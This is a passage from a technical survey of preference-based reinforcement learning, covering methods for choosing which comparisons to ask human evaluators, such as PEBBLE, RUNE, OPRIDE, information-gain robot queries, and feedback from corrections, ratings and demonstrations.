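Wrong answers are harder to deal with. Christiano and colleagues corrected for them by assuming that 10% of answers are random, which means 5% are wrong. In the *B-Pref* experiments, the same correction helped only slightly with the mistaken teacher on Walker.

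### Which questions to ask, and when

The benchmark also compared query criteria for PEBBLE on Quadruped. Selecting pairs on which the ensemble disagreed, or for which the prediction was close to 50%, worked better than random selection. Selecting pairs that differed as much as possible from one another was no better than random and took longer to compute. In the earlier PEBBLE experiments on easier robots, no criterion did better than random selection.

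The better criteria also led the simulated teacher that can declare ties to declare more of them. The benchmark doesn't measure answering time, and people probably take longer to judge close pairs, so the criteria that need the fewest answers in simulation may not save the most time.

PEBBLE spreads questions evenly across sessions, whereas Christiano and colleagues asked more early on. Doubling or halving the size of the first sessions, with the total number of questions held constant, made no large difference on most tasks. A designer can probably schedule the sessions to suit the evaluator, as long as they continue while the agent learns.

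### Getting more from each answer

Several later methods kept most of PEBBLE and changed one part. SURF, which Jongjin Park and colleagues published in 2022, also trains the reward model on pairs that nobody has judged. If the model gives one clip a very high probability of being preferred, say 99%, SURF uses that prediction as a pseudo-label, treating it as if it were a person's answer. It also trims judged clips to slightly different lengths and keeps the answer, which gives the model more examples from the same judgement. Park and colleagues reported better results than PEBBLE for the same number of answers on walking and robot arm tasks. The extra training takes little computation, but pseudo-labels can't correct the reward model when it gives the wrong clip a high probability.

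RUNE, by Xinran Liang and colleagues (2022), changes how the agent explores after the questions have begun. It gives the agent a bonus for steps on which the networks in the reward ensemble disagree. If three networks score a step 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the agent earns the average of 0.5 plus a bonus based on the spread. A step that all three score 0.5 earns no bonus. The agent therefore looks for behaviour whose value is unclear, which the evaluator can then compare. On Meta-World, Liang and colleagues found that this took fewer answers and fewer simulated steps than rewarding novelty alone. The bonus adds little computation because the ensemble already exists.

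Xiao Hu and colleagues argued in 2023 that many queries improve the reward model for behaviour that no longer matters to the current agent. A question about a robot lying on its back may be very informative but of little use to an agent that no longer falls over. Their method draws queries from recent behaviour and trains the agent more on recent experience. It takes a few lines of code and, in their experiments, substantially reduced the number of answers and the amount of simulation needed. As in dueling posterior sampling, though, the evaluator may end up comparing runs of nearly the same policy.

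### Planning in a learned model

PEBBLE and these extensions still learn by trial and error in the simulator. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, added a learned transition model, so that the agent can try out actions in its own predictions first. Before each real step, it imagines many sequences of actions and looks for one with a high value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\bar r_t+\lambda_r\sigma^r_t+\lambda_d\sigma^d_t\bigr)+\gamma^H\bigl(\bar q+\lambda_q\sigma^q\bigr).$$

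Here $\bar r_t$ is the average predicted reward at step $t$, and $\bar q$ estimates the value of what follows after $H$ steps. The $\sigma$ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, the environment's dynamics and that later value, respectively, and the algorithm adjusts the weights $\lambda$ automatically. The agent takes only the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. Once the budget of answers runs out, it switches to an ordinary learned policy.

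For every real step, the planner simulates six rounds of 512 sequences, each 7 or 11 steps long. That makes about 3,000 sequences, or more than 21,000 simulated steps.

Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten Meta-World tasks with budgets of 500 to 10,000 answers, all from a program. They averaged the success rate over the whole of training, so faster learning gave a higher score. UBP2 averaged 76.1%, compared with 60.8% for RUNE and 61.6% for Meta-Reward-Net, neither of which uses a transition model. A version of UBP2 that planned without the uncertainty bonuses or the new query criterion reached 62.6%, so planning alone accounted for very little of the gain.

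Removing the bonus for uncertain rewards, the idea behind RUNE, lowered the average only to 75.5%. Removing the query criterion lowered it to 69.3%. This criterion scores each pair by adding the spread of the ensemble's predictions to the average predicted probability that the first clip wins. A pair for which every network predicts 0.95 scores 0.95, while predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 score only about 0.83. The criterion can therefore rank a pair with a clear winner above one on which the networks disagree, the opposite of Christiano and colleagues' rule. People might find pairs with a clear winner easier to judge, but no person judged them.

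On one door-opening task, UBP2 had an average success rate of 0.1% when it chose pairs with predictions near 50%, although the same rule had worked well for PEBBLE on Quadruped. So a query criterion that works with one algorithm may not work with another. Planning also has limits, since methods without a transition model did better than UBP2 at making a simulated cheetah run when the input was camera images.

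### Learning from a fixed collection

Offline preference-based learning needs no simulator or other interaction with the environment during training. The algorithm starts with a fixed collection of recorded behaviour without rewards. It obtains comparisons of clips from the collection, trains a reward model on them, and uses the model to score the whole collection. It then learns a policy from the scored recordings. This suits robots and other systems on which experiments are expensive, but the agent can't learn much about behaviour that the recordings don't contain.

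Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) reduced the budget to ten answers per task in *OPRIDE*. They point out that a question can improve the reward model without helping to find the best policy. Suppose two actions both end the task early for an uncertain reward, and two others lead to much better states. Comparing the first pair removes a lot of uncertainty about rewards, but a good policy would choose neither action.

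OPRIDE therefore trains at least two reward models, estimates long-term values $V_i$ and $V_j$ from them, and asks about the trajectories that maximise

$$\bigl|\bigl(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1)\bigr)-\bigl(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2)\bigr)\bigr|.$$

If one model assigns the two trajectories values of 10 and 4 and the other assigns them 5 and 7, the result is $|6-(-2)|=8$. The models predict different winners, so the answer will contradict one of the predictions. If the values are 10 and 9 in one model and 5 and 4 in the other, the result is 0, because both models predict the same winner by the same margin.

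With so few answers, some estimated rewards will be much too high. Where the value estimates differ most, OPRIDE lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7. A reward ten steps away then counts for 3% of its value instead of 90%, so distant, uncertain rewards have little influence on the agent.

OPRIDE scored highest on eight of ten Meta-World tasks, compared with four other offline methods that also received ten answers. On a peg-insertion task, it scored 79.0, while the next best method scored 67.4 and OPRL, which selects queries by disagreement between reward models, scored 3.5. Training took about an hour on one graphics card.

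Much of OPRIDE's performance, however, came from the recordings. Each collection had 1,000 trajectories, of which 50 came from a program that could already do the task, with some noise added. Yang and colleagues also trained agents with every reward set to zero. On a pushing task these agents scored 57.5, while OPRIDE scored 59.1. Offline algorithms keep the agent close to recorded behaviour, which can be enough by itself to produce such a score. The answers clearly mattered on a sweeping task, where OPRIDE scored 78.5 and the agents trained without reward scored 29.0. Ten answers were not always enough. On a hammering task, the score rose from 50.3 with 10 answers to 75.9 with 20, and then levelled off at about 80.

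A method that needs few comparisons can still involve long waits between them. OPRIDE retrains its value estimates before every question, with 10,000 training steps before the first and 100,000 before the tenth, so an evaluator would spend most of the session waiting for the next pair.

### Learning about the environment before any comparison

PEBBLE explores before the first question but learns its reward model from nothing. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, moved more of the learning ahead of the questions. Their method, FB-PbRL, first uses recordings without rewards to learn how often an agent will reach each state in the future. It stores this knowledge in two networks, $F$ and $B$, which it trains so that

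$$F(s,a,z)^{T}B(s',a')$$

approximates the discounted number of future visits to $(s',a')$, starting from action $a$ in state $s$. The vector $z$, usually a few hundred numbers, specifies the task. The value of an action is then $F(s,a,z)^{T}z$, so once the algorithm has found $z$, it has a policy as well.

The algorithm uses the comparisons to find $z$. It averages $B$ over each clip and looks for a $z$ that is more similar to the preferred clips than to the others. For example, suppose the preferred clip has the average $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the other has $(0.6, -0.8)$. With $z=(1,0)$, the similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, and the predicted probability of the evaluator's answer is 0.55. With $z=(0,1)$, they are 0.6 and −0.8, and the probability is 0.80, so the algorithm moves $z$ towards $(0,1)$. This step requires no reward model. The algorithm then adjusts the networks as well, because general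 knowledge about the environment may not describe a particular task very precisely.

With 2,000 simulated answers per task, FB-PbRL averaged 763 points on four Walker tasks, while the best competing offline method averaged 254. On four Quadruped tasks, the averages were 847 and 631. Using 200 answers instead of 2,000 lowered the Quadruped results by only about 10%. On Walker, FB-PbRL overtook its strongest competitor within about an hour, excluding the initial training of $F$ and $B$, which several tasks can share.

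It also performs poorly on some tasks. In one, a point had to reach the bottom right corner of a maze-like area that the recordings rarely covered, and the average score was 6.

### Leaving the easy questions to a model

Another way to reduce the number of comparisons a person has to make is to use a different model for some of them. Vision-language embedding models such as CLIP turn images and text into lists of numbers and measure how well they match. An image of an open door should match the words "open the door" better than an image of a closed one. A program can score each frame of two clips this way and choose the clip with the higher total, but the scores are too crude for precise movements.

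Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, combined such a model with PEBBLE. Their method, ROVED, compares each of the embedding model's answers with the reward model's prediction. The measure of conflict is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to that answer. With thresholds of, say, 0.5 and 3, three cases are possible:

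| Reward model's probability for the answer | Conflict | What ROVED does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.11 | Keeps the answer |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | May ask the oracle |
| 0.02 | 3.91 | Reverses the answer |

The oracle can be a person or a large vision-language model such as Gemini, which is more accurate than CLIP but slower and more expensive. ROVED also uses the oracle's answers to train two small layers on top of the embedding model, so that the embedding model's later answers improve. The additional computation is scoring the images and training these layers.

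On robot arm tasks from Meta-World, ROVED matched or exceeded PEBBLE's performance with 50% to 80% fewer oracle answers. It also outperformed SURF with the same number of oracle answers. After adapting an embedding model to one task, Ghosh and colleagues reused it on related tasks, which raised the total saving to between 75% and 90%.

This check is weaker than an independent judgement, because the reward model has learned partly from the embedding model's answers. If both models make the same mistake, the comparison is not sent to the oracle. In OpenAI's experiment, a gripper only appeared to hold an object, and a model judging images could easily mistake that for a real grasp.

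The person's time is also likely to fall by less than the number of answers she gives. Suppose 800 of 1,000 questions are easy and take 3 seconds each, while the other 200 are hard and take 9. Answering all of them takes 70 minutes. If the model answers the easy ones, the person gives 80% fewer answers but still spends 30 minutes on the hard ones, so her time falls by only 57%.

### Does "feedback efficiency" save human effort?

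In most of these studies, feedback efficiency means that an agent reaches a given score with fewer answers. The table shows who gave them.

| Method | Answers per task | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE, standard tasks | 400 to 50,000 | Program |
| PEBBLE, new behaviours | 50 to 200 | The researchers |
| UBP2 | 500 to 10,000 | Program |
| OPRIDE, Meta-World | 10 | Program |
| OPRIDE, Atari | 750 | 15 people |
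| FB-PbRL, walking and navigation | 2,000 | Program |

As in the earlier experiments, the counts leave out the answers used for tuning. For *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues tuned every algorithm's settings separately for each task.

Yang and colleagues tested OPRIDE with 15 people who had gaming experience, each of whom made 50 comparisons for each of five Atari games. OPRIDE beat the other offline methods on all five. In Breakout, for example, it scored 257 and the next best method scored 154. Its advantage therefore held with human answers, but the test used 750 answers per game, far more than ten. The study doesn't report how long people took to answer.

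The results for FB-PbRL are more mixed. Yang and colleagues also trained it on existing collections of human answers about robot manipulation. On a button-pressing task, FB-PbRL succeeded 71.2% of the time and LiRE, an earlier offline method, 70.0%, a difference well within the variation between runs. On two pen-handling tasks with a robot hand, FB-PbRL did better than its strongest competitor on one (89.0 against 75.1) and worse on the other (70.2 against 76.3). None of these results matches its advantage with a simulated teacher on Walker, where it tripled the best competing score. Human error may not be the reason, because the tasks and recordings also differed.

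## Robot questions chosen so that people can answer them

PEBBLE and its successors choose questions by rough measures of uncertainty, such as disagreement between a few neural networks. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, an algorithm can calculate much more precisely what each answer would reveal about the weights. Robotics researchers have developed such calculations since 2017. Their first criterion could select questions that nobody can answer, so later criteria also considered how hard each question is for the evaluator.

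### Ruling out reward weights

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons to learn how a simulated car should drive. Utility is a linear function, $w^T\psi(\tau)$, of features such as speed and distance from other cars. As in other Bayesian methods, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the weights $w$. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each $w$ by the probability of that answer given $w$. The results add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume that the answer removed. The algorithm then rescales them to add up to 1.

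Volume removal means asking the question that removes the most. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, use the less helpful of the two possible answers as the measure:

$$\max_{\tau_1,\tau_2}\ \min\{1-\bar p,\ \bar p\},\qquad \bar p=\mathbb{E}_w\bigl[\Pr(\tau_1\succ\tau_2\mid w)\bigr]$$

If the average predicted probability $\bar p$ is 0.9, one answer removes 10% of the volume and the other 90%, so the question is guaranteed to remove only 10%. At $\bar p=0.5$, either answer removes half, which is the largest reduction a question can guarantee. Unlike APRIL's criterion, which favours behaviour worth keeping, this one only measures how much a question narrows down the weights.

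Sadigh and colleagues' algorithm constructed new trajectories for each question instead of choosing from a stored list. It learned faster than versions without this step or without active selection. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) notes that the criterion is submodular, meaning that extra questions bring diminishing returns. This guarantees that choosing one question at a time removes at least 90% as much volume as the best possible strategy if the evaluator answers about 2.3 times as many questions.

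### Two identical runs

The formula allows the two runs to be identical. If they are, every weight vector predicts each answer with probability 0.5, so either answer halves the probability of every weight vector. That removes half the volume, but rescaling restores the original distribution. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved that such a question is always optimal under volume removal. The method had worked in practice only because the optimiser usually settled on another solution before finding this one.

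Questions about different runs can be nearly as useless. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that is learning how fast it should move, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. If it tries to split the range in half, it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, a difference hardly anyone could see.

### Information gain

Their alternative is to maximise information gain:

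$$I=H(\bar p)-\mathbb{E}_w\bigl[H(p_w)\bigr],\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $p_w$ is the probability that a person with weights $w$ chooses the first run. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 for a certain answer to 1 for a coin toss. The first term is the algorithm's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the algorithm knew the person's weights, so it is high for questions the person would answer almost at random.

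Suppose a robot carries a plate past a vase, and the features are its speed and its distance from the vase. The weight vectors $(1,0)$, where only speed matters, and $(0,1)$, where only distance matters, are equally likely. Question 1 shows two identical runs. In question 2, run 1 is 3 units faster, while run 2 passes 3 units further from the vase.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing run 1 if only speed matters | 0.50 | 0.95 |
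| Chance of choosing run 1 if only distance matters | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Volume removed by either answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Entropy of the predicted answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Expected entropy once the weights are known | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.72 bits |

Volume removal gives the questions the same score, but only the second is informative. Information gain, like Wilson and colleagues' expected belief change, is zero when both weight vectors give the same prediction, however easy the question is.

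The table also shows the danger of choosing the question with the highest average predicted entropy, which is the entropy of the answer under each weight vector, averaged over the vectors. Information gain subtracts this average. It is largest for question 1, where a person with either set of weights would have to guess. Bıyık and Sadigh describe their 2018 objective as maximising this average, although in practice they ranked questions by volume removal. PEBBLE's rule of choosing pairs with predictions near 50% has a related weakness, because a prediction near 50% may mean either that the model is unsure or that the two clips are equally good.

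Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal. With 500,000 candidate pairs and 100 sampled weight vectors, either criterion needs 50 million predicted probabilities per question. Sources disagree on whether information gain has a theoretical guarantee. Bıyık and colleagues derived one like that for volume removal. But Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, write that no guarantee is known, and cite *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a later paper from the same line of work as Bıyık and colleagues' derivation.

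### Testing the questions on people

Bıyık and colleagues first measured how fast the robot learned from simulated people, using 100 random sets of weights on each of four tasks. On all four, the robot learned the weights faster with information gain than with volume removal. The simulated people also made fewer mistakes with information gain than with volume removal, especially in the early questions, but only slightly fewer than with random questions.

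The researchers then recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into a basket, and 12 people for a reaching task with a real Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the features, to encourage consistent answers. Each then answered 30 questions, 15 from each criterion, in random order, without knowing which criterion had produced them. After each question, they rated how easy it was to choose and said whether they could tell the two runs apart.

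Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier on all three tasks. Volume removal produced several pairs that they couldn't tell apart, and the difference from information gain was significant for driving and tossing. After these two tasks, participants compared the best trajectory under each set of learned weights and significantly preferred the one from information gain. This suggests that easier questions led to better learning. The study reports no answering times, and it could not count participants' wrong answers because nobody knew their true weights.

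### "About equal", and when to stop

Bıyık and colleagues also tested an "about equal" button with simulated people. In their model, a person presses it 46% of the time when two runs have the same reward and 10% of the time when the rewards differ by 3. With the button, two identical runs are no longer an optimal question under volume removal. The button reduced wrong answers and sped up learning with both criteria, partly because the algorithm can also learn from "about equal" answers.

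The algorithm decides when to stop by subtracting a penalty from each question's information gain. If the best remaining question would gain 0.08 bits and its penalty is 0.1, the session ends. Bıyık and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal under their model. The penalty can reflect how long a question takes to answer or how hard it is to interpret. In one version, the penalty is smaller if the two runs differ mainly in a single feature. Someone still has to express the evaluator's effort in bits, which the researchers did by tuning the penalty on simulated people.

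### Waiting for the next question

A carefully chosen question saves little time if the evaluator has to wait long for it. In five simulated tasks, Bıyık and Sadigh measured average waits of 79 to 189 seconds per question when the algorithm computed one question at a time. At 79 seconds each, 150 questions about driving would take 3.3 hours of waiting. Computing ten questions together reduced the average to between 4 and 6 seconds per question, which would cut the total wait for the driving questions to about 14 minutes. Part of this saving came from drawing 500,000 random pairs in advance, which the one-at-a-time version did not do.

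The ten highest-scoring questions may be almost the same, so a batch also needs variety. The most successful of Bıyık and Sadigh's four methods starts with the 200 highest-scoring questions, finds the two most similar, and discards the one with the lower score, repeating this until ten remain. *Batch Active Learning Using Determinantal Point Processes* (2019) instead uses a family of probability distributions that favour varied sets. It tunes its settings on 100 simulated reward functions before testing on 100 others, so tuning requires no human answers.

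In an artificial test, choosing questions in batches took more questions than choosing them one at a time, because each batch is chosen before any of its questions are answered. On the tossing task and a simulated lunar lander, however, the one-at-a-time version learned poorly, probably because its optimiser got stuck.

Ten people then answered 150 questions generated in batches. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and 100 for tossing. Most participants had similar driving preferences, but one preferred a collision to leaving the road.

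### Ranking many states at once

Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, let the evaluator judge whole groups of states. Their interface shows 2,000 states as points on a map, with similar states close together. The evaluator hovers over points to see pictures of the robot, draws loops around groups that look equally good, and ranks the groups. The algorithm treats every state in a higher group as better than every state in a lower one. Five groups of 40 states therefore yield $10\cdot 40\cdot 40=16{,}000$ comparisons, although many are nearly redundant.

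As the reward model improves, the algorithm redraws the map so that states with similar estimated rewards move closer together, which makes later groups easier to find. Zhang and colleagues also tried asking people to give each group a numeric score, but people found this difficult.

On a reaching task, the method needed an estimated 1,330 seconds of human time to match the best result from comparing single states, which took 3,345 seconds. Teaching a simulated cheetah to stand on its head took 1,800 seconds instead of 12,489. On a third task, the two methods did equally well.

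Most of this human time is hypothetical because programs gave the answers. To estimate it, the researchers assumed 3 seconds per comparison and timed a person on a few rounds of ranking. A person answered the questions for a full training run on two of the tasks, and the results were similar to or better than those with programs answering. The method works only when a single picture shows whether the robot is doing well, so it could not teach a backflip. The shorter experiments took about 6 hours of computing and the longer ones about 60.

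### Aiming at behaviour instead of weights

Volume removal and information gain both choose questions to identify the exact weights, even when different weights lead to the same behaviour. If a delivery robot avoids the lawn whether the penalty for crossing it is 5 or 50, the evaluator gains nothing by answering questions that narrow down the penalty within that range.

In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) consider how much worse a robot's path would be if it learned the wrong weights. Suppose that, under weights B, the best path for weights A has a cost of 15 and the best path for B has a cost of 10. If B is correct, learning A instead raises the cost by half. The algorithm looks for two plausible weight vectors for which mistaking either one for the other would greatly raise the cost, and shows the evaluator the best path for each.

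The two paths tend to differ clearly, which also makes the choice easier. In the simulated driving task, answers to the regret method's questions had an average 94% chance of being correct, compared with 84% for information gain. Both methods led to equally good driving, although information gain found more accurate weights. In a navigation task with 19 features, the regret method found the best path in nearly all trials after five questions, while information gain still left large errors in some. The regret method needs a planner that can find the best path for any weights, and Wilde and colleagues did not test it on people.

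Ellis and colleagues let the designer define what it means for two reward functions to agree. For example, two functions might agree if they rank the same trajectories in the same order. If $f(w,w')$ measures this agreement and $q$ is one of the possible answers to question $Q$, their criterion is

$$\max_Q\ \sum_{q\in Q}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\bigl[\Pr(q\mid Q,w)\,\Pr(q\mid Q,w')\,f(w,w')\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}_w\bigl[\Pr(q\mid Q,w)\bigr]}.$$

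This criterion is the expected agreement between two weight vectors drawn at random after the person answers. If two remaining vectors differ only in their penalty for grass, and the robot will work indoors, they already agree on everything that matters there. A question about grass would not improve this criterion, even if its information gain were high.

The approach is useful when the robot learns in one setting and works in another. In one simulation, the algorithm asked questions about one model of robot arm to learn where a different model should hold a spoon for a patient. It learned rewards that suited the second arm better than choosing questions by information gain did. The researchers still specified the form of the reward, though here it was a distance from an unknown point rather than a weighted sum. The designer also needs sample trajectories from the setting where the robot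 will work. Programs answered all the questions, and Ellis and colleagues leave large neural networks to future work.

### Changing the environment as well

The environment limits what a question can reveal. If a delivery area has no gravel, no pair of routes there can show how the evaluator feels about gravel. *CRED* therefore designs an environment for each question, for instance by changing road surfaces or moving objects on a table.

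Within each candidate environment, the method draws varied weight vectors from the current distribution and computes the best trajectory for each as if those weights were correct, which is the counterfactual reasoning in its full name. It then selects the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. An outer search compares environments and keeps the one with the best pair. The researchers list the heavy computation this nested search requires as a limitation. The method also assumes a linear reward with known features and a simulator that can reproduce every environment it proposes.

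In the study with 25 people mentioned earlier, participants answered six questions per method on each of two tasks. The researchers told them what to prefer, such as keeping a cup of coffee away from electronics, so that they could compare the learned reward with a known one. With CRED, the median correlation between the two rewards was 0.97 on the table task and 0.78 on a navigation task. With random trajectories in random environments, it was 0.75 and 0.57, though the difference on the table task was not statistically significant. Participants also reported less mental workload with CRED.

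In simulation, the random trajectories had been competitive with CRED on navigation. They did not have to reach the goal, so they covered a wider range of features. People found them harder to interpret, a difficulty that does not affect a simulated evaluator.

### Building a question directly

Scoring hundreds of thousands of candidate pairs is slow, and the best question may not be among them. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, calculate what the best pair should look like. They represent the evaluator's ideal as a point $w$ in the same space as the options and assume that she prefers the closer one. The probability that she prefers option $p$ to option $q$ is

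$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d_q-d_p}{\sigma_0\sqrt{d_q^2+d_p^2}}\right),$$

where $d_p$ and $d_q$ are the squared distances from her ideal to the options, $\sigma_0$ sets the noise, and $\Phi$ is the sigmoid or a similar curve. Suppose her ideal is at 1 on a line and $\sigma_0=0.5$. She picks the closer option 63% of the time when the options are at −0.1 and 0.1, 88% when they are at −1 and 1, and again 63% when they are at −10 and 10. Very similar options are hard to tell apart, and very different ones may offer no common basis for comparison.

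The algorithm centres each pair of options on its current estimate of the person's ideal, places them along the direction in which that estimate is least certain, and searches for the best distance between them. Nadagouda and colleagues used it to tune the controller of a simulated wheeled robot, where it produced smaller tracking errors than random questions or selection from a pool. Selection from a pool sometimes came close but took more computation. The method requires a space in which distance from a single ideal point explains people's choices, but the reward doesn't have to be linear.

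### When random questions are good enough

Random questions worked about as well as questions selected by calculation in some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks and on the easier robots in PEBBLE's experiments. Both studies used neural reward models, whose uncertainty is hard to estimate. Active selection has done better in the robot studies that learn four weights, probably because a distribution over so few weights is much easier to calculate.

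The advantage of a calculated question over a random one has to justify the wait. If an answer takes 4 seconds and computing a driving question takes 79 seconds, an evaluator could answer about 20 random questions while one is computed. Computing questions in batches reduces that number to a little over two. In Bıyık and Sadigh's experiments, random questions were often redundant, and the batch methods clearly did better for the same computing time.

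Such calculations also work with nonlinear rewards. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, by Biyik, Huynh and colleagues, models the reward with a Gaussian process, a flexible model that also estimates the uncertainty in its predictions. An algorithm can use that estimate to calculate which question to ask.

With a linear model, a missing feature can also distort the choice of questions. Suppose the person in the vase example dislikes noise, which is not one of the model's features, and the faster run is louder. She chooses the slower run, and the algorithm assigns a 95% probability to her caring only about distance from the vase. It will then avoid questions whose answers it predicts with high confidence. Random questions would include some of these, and her answers might reveal the mistake.

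## Combining comparisons with ratings, corrections and demonstrations

In the previous section's robot examples, the evaluator always chose between two runs. If a robot arm carries a knife too close to someone, the evaluator may find it more natural to push the arm away, rate the run 2 out of 10, or show the robot a better path. Some systems accept several of these kinds of feedback, and later frameworks describe them all with a single formula.

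### Re-ranking paths or moving the arm

In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) argued that people can improve a robot's path more easily than they can demonstrate the best one. A person demonstrating with a many-jointed arm has to position the whole arm correctly at every moment, not just the hand. Their system learned to move items at a grocery checkout. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) tested the approach on 35 household tasks and 16 checkout tasks.

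For each task, the robot proposes several paths, ranked by its current utility function. The user can watch the top five in a simulator and click on one that is better than the first (re-ranking), or she can correct a single point on the path. On the Baxter robot, she makes the correction by moving the arm, which feels almost weightless while she holds its wrist. On the PR2 robot, she drags a marker on a screen.

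Either response gives the algorithm a path $\bar y$ that is better than the proposed path $y$, so it can treat both as comparisons. It then updates the weights of a linear utility function:

$$w\leftarrow w+\phi(\bar y)-\phi(y)$$

The features $\phi$ include pairs of object properties, such as "liquid" and "electronic", so if the user moves a glass of water away from a laptop, the robot also learns something about carrying coffee past a phone.

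The improvement can be small. If the proposed path is worth 4 to the user, the best path 9 and her corrected path 5, her correction closes a fraction $\alpha=0.2$ of the gap. When her improvements average at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap, the average regret after $T$ rounds is at most proportional to $1/(\alpha\sqrt T)$. A user whose improvements are half as large therefore needs four times as many rounds for the same guarantee.

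To measure ranking quality, Jain and colleagues had experts rate 2,100 household paths from 1 to 5. They divided the rating of the robot's top-ranked path by the best rating available. This ratio averaged 0.85 over 20 rounds of feedback, starting with an untrained robot. A planner with hand-coded preferences scored 0.44, and one that ignored preferences scored 0.38. The robot's average includes the early rounds, so it probably understates the quality of the final rankings.

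Seven students then trained the robots, five on Baxter and two on PR2. Each worked through ten tasks and gave feedback until satisfied with the top-ranked path. They averaged about three re-rankings and two corrections per task, and made more corrections on harder tasks. A correction can fix one bad point precisely, and helps when all the proposed paths are bad. Training Baxter took 5.5 minutes per task, or about a minute for each piece of feedback. That is much longer than the few seconds needed to compare two short clips, but five or six pieces were enough for each task.

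Jain and colleagues conjecture from these counts that re-ranking is easier than correcting. The evidence is weak, because people may have re-ranked more often when it was more useful. The study didn't measure workload or time the two kinds of feedback separately.

### Ratings for a bottle handover

A rating can also set the scale for comparisons. Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016), in *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, taught a robot arm to hand a 1.5-litre water bottle to a person walking up to it. After each handover, the person could rate it from 1 to 10 or compare it with another one. The algorithm looks for scores $\hat R$ that minimise

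$$-\sum_i\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat R_i^{+}-\hat R_i^{-}}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_p}\right)+\frac{1}{2\sigma_r^2}\sum_j\bigl(\tilde R_j-\hat R_j\bigr)^2+\hat R^{T}K^{-1}\hat R.$$

The first term, in which $\hat R_i^{+}$ is the score of the preferred handover, penalises scores that disagree with the comparisons. The second penalises scores that differ from her ratings $\tilde R_j$. The third uses a similarity matrix $K$ to keep the scores of similar handovers close together. If she rates handover A as 9 and says that B was better, the first two terms tend to push B's score above 9, even though she never rated B. Comparisons alone would show only that B ranks above A.

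The robot adjusted seven settings, such as the stiffness of the arm and how readily the fingers let go. It needed 40 handovers before the first policy update and 10 for each later one. The learned scores let it evaluate many other combinations of values without more handovers. The evaluator had to walk up and take the bottle for each handover, so this method uses much more of her time than watching clips.

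Over five repetitions, the estimated reward rose from 6.8 to about 8. People mostly gave ratings for very good or very bad handovers, such as one where the robot didn't let go, which suggests that they used numbers when they were sure. Kupcsik and colleagues say that comparisons are usually easier to make, but they didn't measure this. They tested only one object with a few people, and the final reward of about 8 was estimated by the same kind of model that guided the robot's learning.

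*Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) starts from 1,000 recorded handovers between people and adds preference learning. In user studies, a robot that adapted to the receiver's movements was faster and more comfortable to use than one that assumed the receiver was standing still. The studies compared two ways of moving, so they don't show how much the preferences contributed.

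### Demonstrations before comparisons

In Christiano and colleagues' method, if an agent never reaches the interesting parts of a game, the evaluator has nothing useful to compare. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used demonstrations to solve this problem. The agent first imitated an expert game tester and then improved through comparisons of 1.7-second clips.

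The demonstrations covered three to nine rounds of each game, or 12 to 84 minutes of play. The largest budget of comparisons was 6,800, which would take about nine hours at the researchers' rate of 750 an hour. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. In Qbert, demonstrations plus about 1,100 comparisons did better than 6,800 comparisons alone, and took roughly three hours of human work, including the time spent playing, instead of nine. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require a lot of exploration, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress.

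The demonstrations also provided comparisons without human judgement. The program paired clips from the early agent with clips from the expert and assumed that the expert's were better, which added 1,000 automatic comparisons to the first 500 human ones. These helped in games that were hard to explore but hurt in Breakout, where the expert never used the best strategy, which is to send the ball through a gap and behind the wall. In Enduro, where the expert was fairly poor, demonstrations of any kind made the agent perform worse.

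With about 1,000 comparisons, the agent outperformed pure imitation in seven of the nine games. However, most of these results come from simulated teachers, and the time savings are calculated from the number of answers.

### Every kind of feedback as a choice

These systems each needed their own rule for interpreting each kind of feedback. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a common one, which treats feedback as a choice from a set of options $\mathcal C$. A grounding function $\psi$ translates each option into a trajectory (or a distribution over trajectories), because the reward $r$ only applies to trajectories. The probability that the person chooses option $c$ is then

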